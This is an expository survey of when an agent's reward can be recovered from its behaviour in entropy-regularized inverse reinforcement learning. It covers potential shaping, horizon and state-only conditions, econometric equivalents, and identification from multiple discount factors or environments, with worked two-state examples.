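# Reward identifiability in entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning

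## How much does one agent's behavior reveal about its reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behavior that maximizes it. Specifying the reward is often the hard part. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples of tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to specify as a reward. Demonstrations of driving, however, are easy to collect, since carmakers can get them from their customers.

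Researchers studied this question before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an optimal policy reveals the cost function behind it, and in the 1970s economists tried to recover utility functions from observed choices. When Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in 1998, he noted that it has no unique answer. The range of rewards that fit an agent's behavior depends on how one models the agent. One popular model assumes that the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and under this model the set of rewards that fit has an exact and rather simple description.

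### The setting, and why the policy is not enough

The standard framework is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a numerical reward f(s,a), and moves to a next state s' with probability T(s'|s,a). These probabilities are the transition law, which together with the states and actions makes up the environment. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

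An observer sees the agent's states and actions but not its rewards. Someone who watches for long enough can estimate the policy and the transition law by counting. The fraction of visits to state s on which the agent takes action a converges to π(a|s), and a similar count gives T(s'|s,a).

The policy is enough to imitate an agent in its current environment. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) want the reward so they can predict what the agent will do after its environment changes. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when regulation changes, so a model built from the old rules fails just when a regulator wants to use it. A policy is also a decision rule, and it depends on both what the agent wants and what its environment allows. For example, knowing that a driver dislikes tolls and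 delays still helps predict their route in a new city, where a table of the turns they took in the old one is useless.

### Why ordinary optimal behavior says so little

If an agent simply maximizes its discounted reward, a reward that is the same in every state and for every action can explain any behavior, because all policies earn the same total and are therefore optimal. No amount of data can rule out such a reward. A reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for every other action also explains the observed behavior.

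The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines it for an ordinary optimal agent using discounted visits to state-action pairs. A reward belongs to the set if no other policy's visits would earn more than the demonstrator's. The definition admits only nonnegative rewards that sum to one, because otherwise multiplying any feasible reward by ten would give another. The constant reward also satisfies this normalization, so it remains in the set.

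A stronger assumption is that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. This rules out the constant reward whenever the agent avoids some action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes exactly what ambiguity remains. Any function Ψ of the state can serve as the new value function. A reward then fits if the reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for each action the agent takes, and is smaller than Ψ(s) for each action it avoids. The difference can be any positive size, so an observer cannot tell whether the agent slightly or strongly dislikes an action it never takes.

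### An agent with a taste for randomness

The entropy-regularized agent maximizes something slightly different:

expected Σ γᵗ [ f(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

H is the entropy of the action choice. It is 0 when the agent always takes the same action in state s, and about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. The positive weight λ is the temperature.

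Gleave and Toyer model people with an entropy bonus because people make mistakes. Under the ordinary model, a single mistake by the demonstrator can leave no sensible reward that fits the behavior. The bonus gives every sequence of actions some probability, so the observer can treat mistakes as noise.

The solution takes a few lines. Write V(s) for the soft value function, the best attainable total of discounted reward and entropy bonus from state s, and let

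Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

be the value of taking a now and behaving optimally afterwards. In each state the agent picks probabilities m(a) that maximize Σ m(a)Q(s,a) − λ Σ m(a) log m(a). At the maximum, Q(s,a) − λ log m(a) must be the same for all actions, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would help. So m(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and making the probabilities sum to one gives

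V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The policy gives every action positive probability. A higher temperature λ makes the policy closer to uniform, and as λ falls to zero it approaches the ordinary reward-maximizing policy. Adding a constant to the reward shifts V and Q by the same amount, so the policy doesn't change.

For the observer this is a real improvement. Comparing two actions in the same state gives

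λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

so the frequencies now show how much better one action is than another. At λ = 1, an agent that picks a three times as often as b values it about 1.1 more. The trouble is that the gap is a gap in Q, and Q lumps the reward of the present step together with everything the agent expects later. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, put the asymmetry neatly: the entropy term makes the optimal policy unique for a given reward, while many rewards still lead to the same policy.

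### The theorem

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy π, the transition law T, the discount factor γ and the temperature λ. The observer can estimate π and T by counting the agent's actions and transitions, provided the agent can get from any state to any other, but assumes the values of γ and λ. The analysis excludes sampling error, so any ambiguity about the reward would persist even with infinite data.

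Their Theorem 1 covers any policy that gives every action positive probability. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward function for which π is the optimal policy and v is the soft value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

Most of this follows from the policy equation. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and solving for f then gives the formula, with V in place of v. Every reward that produces π therefore has this form, and there is only one such reward for a given v.

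What the algebra leaves open is the converse. Someone who picks v out of the air and computes f from it needs to know that an agent with reward f really has v as its soft value function, and not some other function V. Cao and colleagues substitute f into the equation for V and look at the scaled difference g = (V − v)/λ, which must satisfy

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp( γ Σ T(s'|s,a) g(s') )

The right-hand side is an average of exponentials, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least the exponential of the average. An average of g is at least its minimum. At the state where g is smallest, the equation therefore implies that the minimum of g is at least γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, the minimum cannot be negative. A similar argument at the state where g is largest shows that the maximum cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere and V equals v. The policy equation then gives π.

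Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k−1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n unknowns, which are the n values of v. Raising v by c in every state only adds (1−γ)c to every reward, so one of these unknowns is harmless. The observer still needs the other n−1 to determine the reward up to a constant.

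We can always choose v = 0, which gives f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). Under this reward every state has the same value, so the agent has no reason to plan. It values each action only for its immediate reward, which is higher for actions it takes more often in that state. Any behavior, however farsighted it looks, therefore has a myopic explanation. Cao and colleagues observe that a common form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which weights trajectories by their summed rewards, implicitly adopts a similar explanation.

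### Potential shaping

Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a)v(s') for some function v. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied it in 1999 as a way to give a learning agent extra rewards as hints without changing what it ends up doing. They proved that it preserves the optimal policies of an ordinary agent in every Markov decision process.

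Adding v(s) − γv(s′) to the reward, where s′ is the state that follows s, doesn't change the agent's behavior because the added terms cancel. On any path, the agent collects an extra v(s₀) − γv(s₁), then γ(v(s₁) − γv(s₂)), and so on. Each value after v(s₀) is added once and subtracted once, so the infinite sum is v(s₀), the value at the starting state, which the agent's actions can't change.

For an ordinary agent in one fixed environment, the feasible reward set includes both potential shaping and the slack on avoided actions. For the entropy-regularized agent, potential shaping is the only ambiguity, so the feasible set is one reward, such as λ log π(a|s), plus all potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues confirm that the entropy-regularized policy leaves strictly less ambiguity than the optimal one. They also let rewards depend on the next state, which adds ambiguity because one can shift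 reward among the possible outcomes of an action as long as its average stays the same. This additional ambiguity doesn't arise with rewards of the form f(s,a).

The cancellation requires an infinite horizon and a reward that can take any form. A finite horizon or restrictions on the reward can remove the ambiguity, as can observing the agent under a second discount factor or in a second environment.

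### Two states and a coin

A two-state example shows how much the reward can vary even when n−1 is only 1. The states are A and B, and the two actions, "stay" and "move", always succeed. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. At every step, the observed agent chooses its action by flipping a fair coin.

The obvious reading is that the agent is indifferent. Setting v = 0 matches this reading by giving everything the same reward, log 0.5 = −0.693. The entropy bonus of 0.693 per step brings the total to exactly zero. Another choice is v(A) = 10 and v(B) = 0.

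| State | Action | Reward if v = 0 | Reward if v(A) = 10, v(B) = 0 | Discounted value of next state | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | stay | −0.693 | 0.307 | 9 | 9.307 |
| A | move | −0.693 | 9.307 | 0 | 9.307 |
| B | stay | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| B | move | −0.693 | −9.693 | 9 | −0.693 |

Under the second reward, shown in the last two columns, the agent receives 9.307 each time it leaves A and −9.693 each time it returns. In A, leaving gives an immediate reward 9 higher than staying, but the agent gives up being in A on the next step, which is worth 10, or 9 after discounting. In B, returning to A gives an immediate reward 9 lower than staying, but the agent gains the same discounted value of 9. The two actions therefore tie in both states, and the agent chooses each with probability 1/2.

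Given the coin flips, the two rewards for staying determine the two for moving. Specifically, f(A,move) must equal 10·f(A,stay) − 9·f(B,stay), and the same holds with A and B exchanged. This reduces the unknown numbers from four to two, but the behavior is equally consistent with v(A) exceeding v(B) by 0, 10 or 1,000.

The two agents would behave differently if "move" stopped working, so that both actions left the agent where it was, while the rewards for the actions stayed the same. The indifferent agent would still choose each action half the time. In state A, the other agent would choose "move" more than 99.9 percent of the time, because the reward for moving is 9 higher than the reward for staying, and moving would no longer lead to a state with lower future value. Before the change, an observer who had inferred the wrong reward would still have predicted the correct probability of each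 action.

### The same failure in a larger problem

Cao and colleagues ran the experiment on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, at λ = 1 and γ = 0.95. They gave the algorithm the exact optimal policy and transition law. From each of six random starting points, it searched for a reward and a value function that reproduce the policy, minimizing the squared error over 2,000 optimization steps. The error fell rapidly to nearly zero. The learned reward's optimal policy differed from the true policy only on the order of one part in ten thousand, but the learned reward did not match the true reward.

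By the count above, the reward has 50 entries here, of which the policy fixes 40 and leaves 10 free. One random problem is a weak test, but the theorem does not depend on it. Someone who judged the learned reward by how well it reproduces the behavior would have seen a near-perfect fit and no sign that anything was wrong.

### An older result, and wider versions

Econometricians derived the same choice rule earlier, using dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a person deciding when to replace a bus engine, for example, receives the reward f(s,a) plus a random shock for each action, drawn afresh every period. The person sees the shocks and picks the action with the largest sum of Q(s,a) and the shock, while the researcher sees only the choice. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing action a is proportional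 to exp(Q(s,a)), as it is for the entropy-regularized agent at λ = 1.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models have the same Q function, policy and distribution over everything the researcher can record when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale. The researcher therefore cannot tell from such data whether a person randomizes or responds to things that nobody else sees.

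Results about one model therefore carry over to the other. John Rust had discussed the identification problem in 1994, and Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that choices determine the reward only up to potential shaping. If that is right, Theorem 1 restates in machine-learning terms a result econometricians had known for nineteen years. Cao and colleagues refer to the economics of the 1970s but cite neither the 1994 nor the 2002 work. Kang's proof that shaping leaves the policy unchanged is shorter than theirs. It only has to check that the shaped Q satisfies the equation for Q, which has just one solution because each application of it shrinks the distance between two candidates by at least the factor γ.

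The 2021 theorem covers finitely many states and actions. Belomestny and colleagues restate it for continuous states with finitely many actions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend it to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards that may differ between steps. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes to the rewards of state-action pairs that occur with probability zero. Similarly, in finite problems, an observer learns nothing about the rewards in a state that the agent can never reach.

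## What extra assumptions make one agent's behavior enough?

If an agent never stops acting and its reward can take any form, the observer needs n−1 more numbers to determine the reward. Extra assumptions can supply them. Some of these assumptions restrict how the agent can behave, so its behavior may show that they are wrong, while others are consistent with any behavior.

### A deadline and a constant reward

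Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, known to the observer, under a reward function that doesn't change. They define two degrees of identifiability. A problem is weakly identifiable if behavior determines the difference in total discounted reward between any two trajectories from the same starting state. It is strongly identifiable if behavior determines the reward of each state and action up to a constant.

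The coin-flipping agent shows where the extra information comes from. The second agent receives 9.307 for leaving A and −9.693 for returning. Suppose it now stops after a known number of steps and receives nothing afterwards, so the terminal reward is 0.

On the last step, only the immediate reward counts. Leaving A gives 9 more reward than staying there, and staying in B gives 9 more than returning to A, so the agent leaves A, or stays in B, with probability 1/(1+e⁻⁹), about 0.9999. One step earlier, the agent also cares where it will be on the last step. Being in A is then worth 10 more than being in B, so the two actions tie, as they did without a deadline, and the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. The same holds at every earlier step. The indifferent agent chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step, including the last.

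The observer can run this calculation in reverse. The last-step frequencies give two differences directly:

f(A,move) − f(A,stay) = log( π(move|A) / π(stay|A) ) = 9

f(B,stay) − f(B,move) = log( π(stay|B) / π(move|B) ) = 9

What remains is how A compares with B. The coin flip in A on the second-to-last step means that 9 = 0.9·(V(A) − V(B)), where V is the value with one decision left, so V(A) − V(B) = 10. With one decision left, V(s) = f(s,stay) − log π(stay|s), and therefore

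f(A,stay) − f(B,stay) = 10 + log π(stay|A) − log π(stay|B) = 10 − 9 = 1

These three differences fix all four rewards up to a constant, so two decisions, starting in A, were enough. For the indifferent agent, the same steps give 0 each time.

This is consistent with the one-agent theorem, which concerns a policy that is the same at every step. With a deadline, the policy changes as the end approaches while the reward stays fixed, and few functions v fit both. The deadline would not help if the reward could also differ between steps. Cao and colleagues show that any function v(t,s) that equals the terminal reward at the deadline would then give a reward that fits the policy.

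Behavior can contradict the assumption that the reward is constant over time. Suppose an agent moves half the time in both states on its last two steps. By the calculation above, a reward that is constant over time would have to be equal everywhere, so the agent would also have to move half the time on all earlier steps. If it moves 90 percent of the time on the third-to-last step, no such reward explains its behavior.

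### Cycle lengths

Deterministic transitions guarantee weak identifiability. The agent chooses a trajectory simply by choosing actions, and at λ = 1 the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward. The log of the ratio between two trajectories' probabilities is therefore the difference in their rewards. (Kim and colleagues leave the entropy bonus undiscounted. If the bonus is discounted as well, the observer has to discount the log-probability of each choice in the same way before adding them up.)

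Recovering rewards for single actions from the totals of whole trajectories is a linear algebra problem. Each total is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and the observer needs enough independent sums to solve for them. Whether enough exist depends on the graph that has a node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can directly follow another. Kim and colleagues prove that if every node can be reached from every other, a weakly identifiable problem is strongly identifiable at long enough horizons exactly when the lengths of the graph's cycles share no common factor above 1.

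The reason is that an agent with cycles of lengths 2 and 3, for example, can combine them into a detour of any length from 2 upwards before heading for its destination, so trajectories of the same length can end at any node. If there is a starting node from which the agent could be at any node after exactly T₀ steps, a horizon of 2T₀ or more is enough. This can be longer than necessary. In the two-state example, T₀ is 2, so the bound gives five decisions (one at the start and one after each of four steps), but two are enough.

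Eric Denardo's 1977 algorithm finds the greatest common factor of the cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of arrows, so the condition is quick to check. If some nodes have no route to others, reaching every node at a common time is still sufficient, but Kim and colleagues do not establish what is necessary.

An action that leaves the agent in place is a cycle of length 1, and one such action is enough to make the reward identifiable. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze of cheese, traps and the scents of females. They advise the neuroscientist to allow the mouse to stay in place.

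Now suppose the maze is a chessboard and the mouse must step to an adjacent square each time, so every path alternates between black and white. Add c to every reward on black squares and subtract c/γ from every reward on white ones. A mouse that starts on black collects an extra c, then γ·(−c/γ) = −c, then γ²c, then −γ²c, and so on. All paths of the same length from the same starting square collect the same extra amount, so the mouse behaves as before under any deadline, and the observer can never learn how the black squares compare with the white ones.

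### Random transitions

With random transitions, even weak identifiability can fail. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and the reward in one state is 10 higher than in the others for every action. The agent cannot influence where it goes, so it chooses its actions uniformly, just as it would if all states had the same reward. An observer therefore can't tell from its behavior that it prefers trajectories through the higher-reward state.

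The example also refutes a formula that Kim and colleagues describe as a common misconception. The formula makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, multiplied by the probability of its transitions. Trajectories through the better state would then be more frequent, but this agent has no way to make them so.

Cao and colleagues extend the finite-horizon result to random transitions and any known terminal reward, under two conditions called full access and full action rank. Full access means that there is a single time at which the agent could be in any state, given where it started. Their Theorem 3 shows that identification requires this. For full action rank, each fixed sequence of actions gives a vector of the expected discounted time that the agent spends in each of the n states. The environment has full action rank if n of these vectors are linearly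 independent. Theorem 4 shows that under both conditions, the policy at each step determines a reward that doesn't change over time, up to an additive constant, provided such a reward exists. With full access but without full action rank, it does not.

The proof uses the fact that λ log π = Q − V holds for every action, including unlikely ones. The observer can therefore work out the value of the starting state along any sequence of actions. Each sequence gives

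V₀(s₀) = (vector of expected times) · v + a known number

where v is the unknown value function at the last decision. The left side is the same for all sequences, so n independent vectors determine v up to a constant, and v gives the reward. In the uniformly random environment all sequences produce the same vector, and the equations say nothing about v.

A simpler sufficient condition is that each state offers as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states. The deterministic results then also hold, with explicit horizons. If the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every state within d steps, d + 1 decisions are enough. In the example, d = 1, so two decisions are enough. If the starting state instead lies on cycles of lengths R and R' with no common factor greater than 1, d + RR' decisions are enough.

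Checking full action rank directly requires going through a number of sequences that grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, avoid this by writing the policy equations for every step and reachable state as one linear system. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the system's solutions leave one free dimension in the reward, which can be checked in polynomial time. The same system can be used to test whether any time-invariant reward fits the observed policy. They also give a way to check weak identifiability when transitions are random, which Kim and colleagues lacked, but it can be slow because it goes through trajectories one at a time.

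Shehab and colleagues tried the method on a 5×5 grid with a horizon of 15, where each move succeeds 90 percent of the time. The reward was identifiable from every starting cell. It was no longer identifiable when they made it impossible to stay in a cell, which turns the grid into the chessboard. It was also not identifiable when the agent started inside a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter, or when a wall forced the agent to begin by walking up the left edge.

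In the last case, the reward became identifiable up to a constant when Shehab and colleagues assumed that it was a weighted sum of the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. This held for all four placements of the landmarks that they show, and in three of them the constant was determined too. The constant remains unknown only when the two distances add up to the same number in every cell, as they do for landmarks in opposite corners. Behavior can also contradict this assumption, since many policies are not optimal for any such weighted sum.

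### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another restriction works without a deadline. If the reward depends on the state but not on the action, it cancels when the observer compares two actions a and b in the same state:

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ Σ [ T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b) ] v(s')

A state-only reward fits the policy exactly when some v solves these equations (Cao and colleagues, Theorem 5). There are n(k−1) equations for n unknowns, so they can easily have no solution. In the two-state example, staying in A and moving from B both lead to A, and the alternatives both lead to B. An agent with a state-only reward must therefore favor staying in A by the same ratio as it favors moving from B. If in both states it stays three times as often as it moves, its reward depends on its actions.

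If a solution exists, Corollary 3 gives the condition for it to be unique up to a constant: no nonconstant function of the state may have the same expected value at the next step under every action. For deterministic transitions, this means that chains of links must connect all states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some common state. The chessboard fails this condition too, because no square leads to both colors in one step.

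Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published a similar condition in 2018, with an algorithm called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning that aims to recover rewards that transfer to new environments. Cao and colleagues point out that the 2018 condition is imprecise about the role of actions. An environment with one action and every transition possible satisfies the linking condition, but an agent there has no choices, so its behavior reveals nothing about its reward.

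The algorithm trains a classifier to tell the agent's transitions from those of a learned policy, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that under deterministic transitions a perfectly trained score equals log π(a|s), which the observer could have obtained by counting the agent's actions in each state. Splitting the score correctly also requires a state-only reward and the linking condition. Under random transitions the score generally depends on which next state occurred, while log π(a|s) does not, so perfect training may be impossible.

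An agent can also pass the state-only test without having a state-only reward. If an agent chooses its action by a fair coin flip in both states, its behavior solves the equations with v(A) = v(B), so the agent looks indifferent. The second agent behaves this way, but its reward depends on its actions.

### Conventions that fit any behavior

The finite-horizon results also assume that the terminal reward is known, and the agent's behavior can't show whether the assumed value is wrong. If we add any function w of the state to the terminal reward and apply potential shaping with the same w to the ordinary reward, the agent's policy doesn't change. An observer who is wrong about the terminal reward by w will therefore infer an ordinary reward that is off by the corresponding shaping term. For example, if the second agent received 10 for ending in A, it would choose its actions uniformly at random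 until the end, and an observer who assumed a terminal reward of 0 would conclude that it was indifferent. The neuroscientist faces this problem if the mouse expects food when someone lifts it out of the maze.

Econometricians usually fix the reward of one action in each state, often at zero. In the bus-engine model, this action is replacing the engine. Kang gives the proof, due to Magnac and Thesmar. If b is the action with reward zero, then

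V(s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,b) V(s') − λ log π(b|s)

This is one equation per state, with a single solution, and V then gives every other reward. Kang calls the assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction". That is right about fit, because any policy that gives every action positive probability has exactly one reward of this form, so the data can never rule out the assumption. But the assumption can still be wrong about what the agent values.

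Suppose the observer of the coin flips assumes that the reward for staying is zero in both states. The equation then gives V = 6.93 in each state and a reward of zero for moving. If the agent is really the second one, the reward for staying is 1 higher in A than in B. Ignoring this difference at every step causes an error of 1/(1−γ) = 10 in the value of being in A rather than B, so the observer misses the difference of 9 between the rewards for moving and staying. The observer therefore wrongly predicts coin flips when "move" stops working.

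A wrong convention does not affect the predicted behavior when known amounts are added to the rewards and the transitions and discount factor stay the same, because the true and inferred rewards still differ by potential shaping. If the transitions change, shaping computed from the old ones generally no longer cancels, so the predictions can be wrong.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where such predictions matter. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car buyers' preferences under the high tax and calculated that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on gas would benefit most citizens, increase revenue and reduce emissions. To the extent that a tax only changes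 what each choice costs, a wrong convention about one option would not distort the predicted response, though it could well distort a prediction about cars that last longer.

Other conventions choose a reward by a mathematical criterion. Belomestny and colleagues use least squares to pick one reward from the feasible set, which gives their statistical estimates a definite target. They say that this choice does not remove the ambiguity. When no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest using least squares to find a reward that depends on the action as little as possible.

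Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, let the reward change over time and look for the one that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the final time step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behavior in it. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. A solution always exists because the reward could change at every step.

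In tests on a 5×5 grid with 50 steps and five true reward changes, the algorithm found all five when it had the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found 3.5 on average with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. Noisy data are easier to explain with a simple reward, so too little data makes the agent's preferences look more stable than they are.

A second version looks for rewards built from as few features as possible. The researchers learned a reward in an open grid and used it to predict behavior in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. The predictions were nearly as good as those from the true reward. Two earlier methods did worse, and in three of the four comparisons their rewards predicted the agent's behavior less well than assuming it would keep its old policy. The true reward in this test used only two features, so the assumption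 of few features was correct.

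## When do two discount factors or two environments reveal the reward?

An agent's choices show how Q(s,a) compares across actions, where Q(s,a) is the present reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or transition law combines these two parts in different proportions. An observer who sees both agents can therefore separate the reward from the future value, just as a shopper can work out the prices of coffee and cake from two receipts that list them in different proportions.

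In the two-state example, the indifferent agent chooses each action with equal probability under any discount factor and any transition law, because all its rewards are equal. The other agent does so only because its extra reward for leaving A equals the value it gives up, and changing the discount factor or the transition law breaks this equality.

| Setting | Extra reward for leaving A | Discounted value given up | Probability of leaving A |
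| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.9, "move" always works | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| γ = 0.5, "move" always works | 9 | 5 | 0.982 |
| γ = 0.9, "move" works half the time | 9 | 8.18 | 0.694 |

At γ = 0.5, A is still worth 10 more than B, but only 5 more after discounting, so leaving A is worth 4 more than staying and has probability 1/(1+e⁻⁴). In the last row, an unreliable "move" raises the difference in value between the states to 18.18, but the agent gives up only half of it on average. In every row, the agent is as likely to stay in B as to leave A.

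An observer who doesn't know the reward can work backwards from the first two rows. Let D be V(A) − V(B) for the agent with γ = 0.9, and D' the same difference for the agent with γ = 0.5. The two policies then give

f(A,move) − f(A,stay) = 0.9D = 4 + 0.5D'

f(A,stay) − f(B,stay) = 0.1D = −4 + 0.5D'

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.8D = 8, so D = 10, which determines the rewards up to a constant. If both agents had chosen their actions with equal probability, the fours would be zeros and D would be 0.

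### Shaping that cancels for both agents

By the one-agent theorem, each agent's behavior determines the reward up to potential shaping. The possible shaping terms depend on γ and T, so they generally differ between the two agents. A wrong reward can fit both agents only if it differs from the true reward by a term that is potential shaping for both.

Cao and colleagues turn this into a condition. Marking the second agent's quantities with a tilde, they call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if

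w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s') for all s and a

implies that w or w̃ is constant. Shaping with a constant function only adds a constant to the reward. Their Theorem 2 therefore says that if two entropy-regularized agents face a value-distinguishing pair, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant.

To find it, the observer writes the one-agent formula for f twice and equates the results:

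λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s'|s,a) ṽ(s')

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for 2n unknowns, the values of v and ṽ. Either value function then gives f. (In the version that Cao and colleagues print, the second value function has lost its tilde in one place.)

With three or more actions, the equations outnumber the unknowns, so behavior can contradict the assumption that the agents share a reward. Even the two-state example allows one check. If the agent with γ = 0.5 left A with probability 0.982 but chose each action with equal probability in B, no reward would fit both agents. Passing the check doesn't prove that the agents share a reward, which is a strong assumption for two different people. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022)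 suggests watching a single agent whose environment changes over time while its reward stays fixed. This requires the agent to adapt fully to each change.

### A condition that a computer can check

The value-distinguishing condition quantifies over all functions of the state, and Cao and colleagues don't test it in their experiments. Rolland and colleagues restate it as the rank of a matrix. Let Tₐ be the n×n matrix whose row s lists the probabilities of each next state after action a in state s, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action a, write down the block

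[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

and stack the k blocks on top of each other. The result has nk rows and 2n columns. Their Theorem 3 says that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. It can never have rank 2n, because the observer can't detect a constant added to every reward. With three agents the required rank is 3n − 1, and so on. The matrix contains no policies, so an experimenter can run the test before observing anyone, although errors in estimated transition laws can make a failing matrix appear to pass.

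Rolland and colleagues show that the rank test also applies when another strongly convex penalty on the policy replaces the entropy bonus. It doesn't apply to an agent that always takes its best action.

If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the test becomes simpler. A shaping term common to both satisfies v − γ₁Tₐv = ṽ − γ₂Tₐṽ for every action, which rearranges to

v − ṽ = Tₐ(γ₁v − γ₂ṽ)

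The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the function γ₁v − γ₂ṽ must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, v and ṽ must both be constant, and the reward is identified up to a constant. This condition holds exactly when stacking the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others gives a matrix of rank n − 1. In the two-state example there is one such difference, and it has rank 1, as required.

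This is also the condition under which one agent's behavior reveals a state-only reward. With a second discount factor, the observer therefore no longer has to assume that the reward depends only on the state, but the second discount factor doesn't help in environments that fail the condition. The mouse's chessboard is one such environment, so the neuroscientist would learn nothing new about black squares compared with white ones by watching a more patient mouse.

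Cao and colleagues also work out a continuous case in which the state is a single number, the agent pushes it up or down subject to Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. In this case, any two different discount factors are enough to reveal the reward, as long as the push moves the state on average.

### Does it work in simulations?

Cao and colleagues repeated their experiment with 10 states and 5 actions, but gave the algorithm two optimal policies, one for γ = 0.95 and one for γ = 0.25. From the same six random starting points, it now consistently found the true reward up to a constant. Its errors were about a tenth as large as with one policy, and Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the optimizer.

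Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The matrix has 36 columns, and its rank was 35 every time, so the reward was always identifiable. This isn't very surprising, because each action in a random environment has its own unrelated transition probabilities, and a shaping term would cancel for both agents only by coincidence.

Their gridworld is a better test because it has more structure. It has 100 cells and four moves, and the reward depends on both the cell and the direction of the move. The agent sometimes slips to a random neighboring cell. The reward could be identified from two agents with the same discount factor but different slip probabilities, 0.2 and 0.4. It could also be identified from two agents that slipped equally often but had different discount factors. The gridworld avoids the chessboard's problem because an agent that walks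 into the edge stays where it is.

### If the observer has the discount factors wrong

All of this assumes that the observer knows both discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that they are unknown in most applications. One of their examples is intensive care, where some physicians wean patients off ventilators sooner than others. This might reflect a difference in patience among physicians with a common goal, but medical charts don't include their discount factors.

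If the observer assumes a wrong discount factor, either no reward fits, which alerts the observer to a problem, or a unique reward fits and is wrong. The second happens in the two-state example if the observer believes that the agent with γ = 0.5 has γ = 0.7. The equations then give D = 20 and a reward that fits perfectly, but every difference between rewards is twice as large as it really is.

Yao and colleagues found the same thing in the smallest of their three test problems. With two agents, every pair of discount factors they tried had a unique reward that fit, and about 40 percent of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With three agents, they searched all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and in all three problems only the true combination had a reward that fit.

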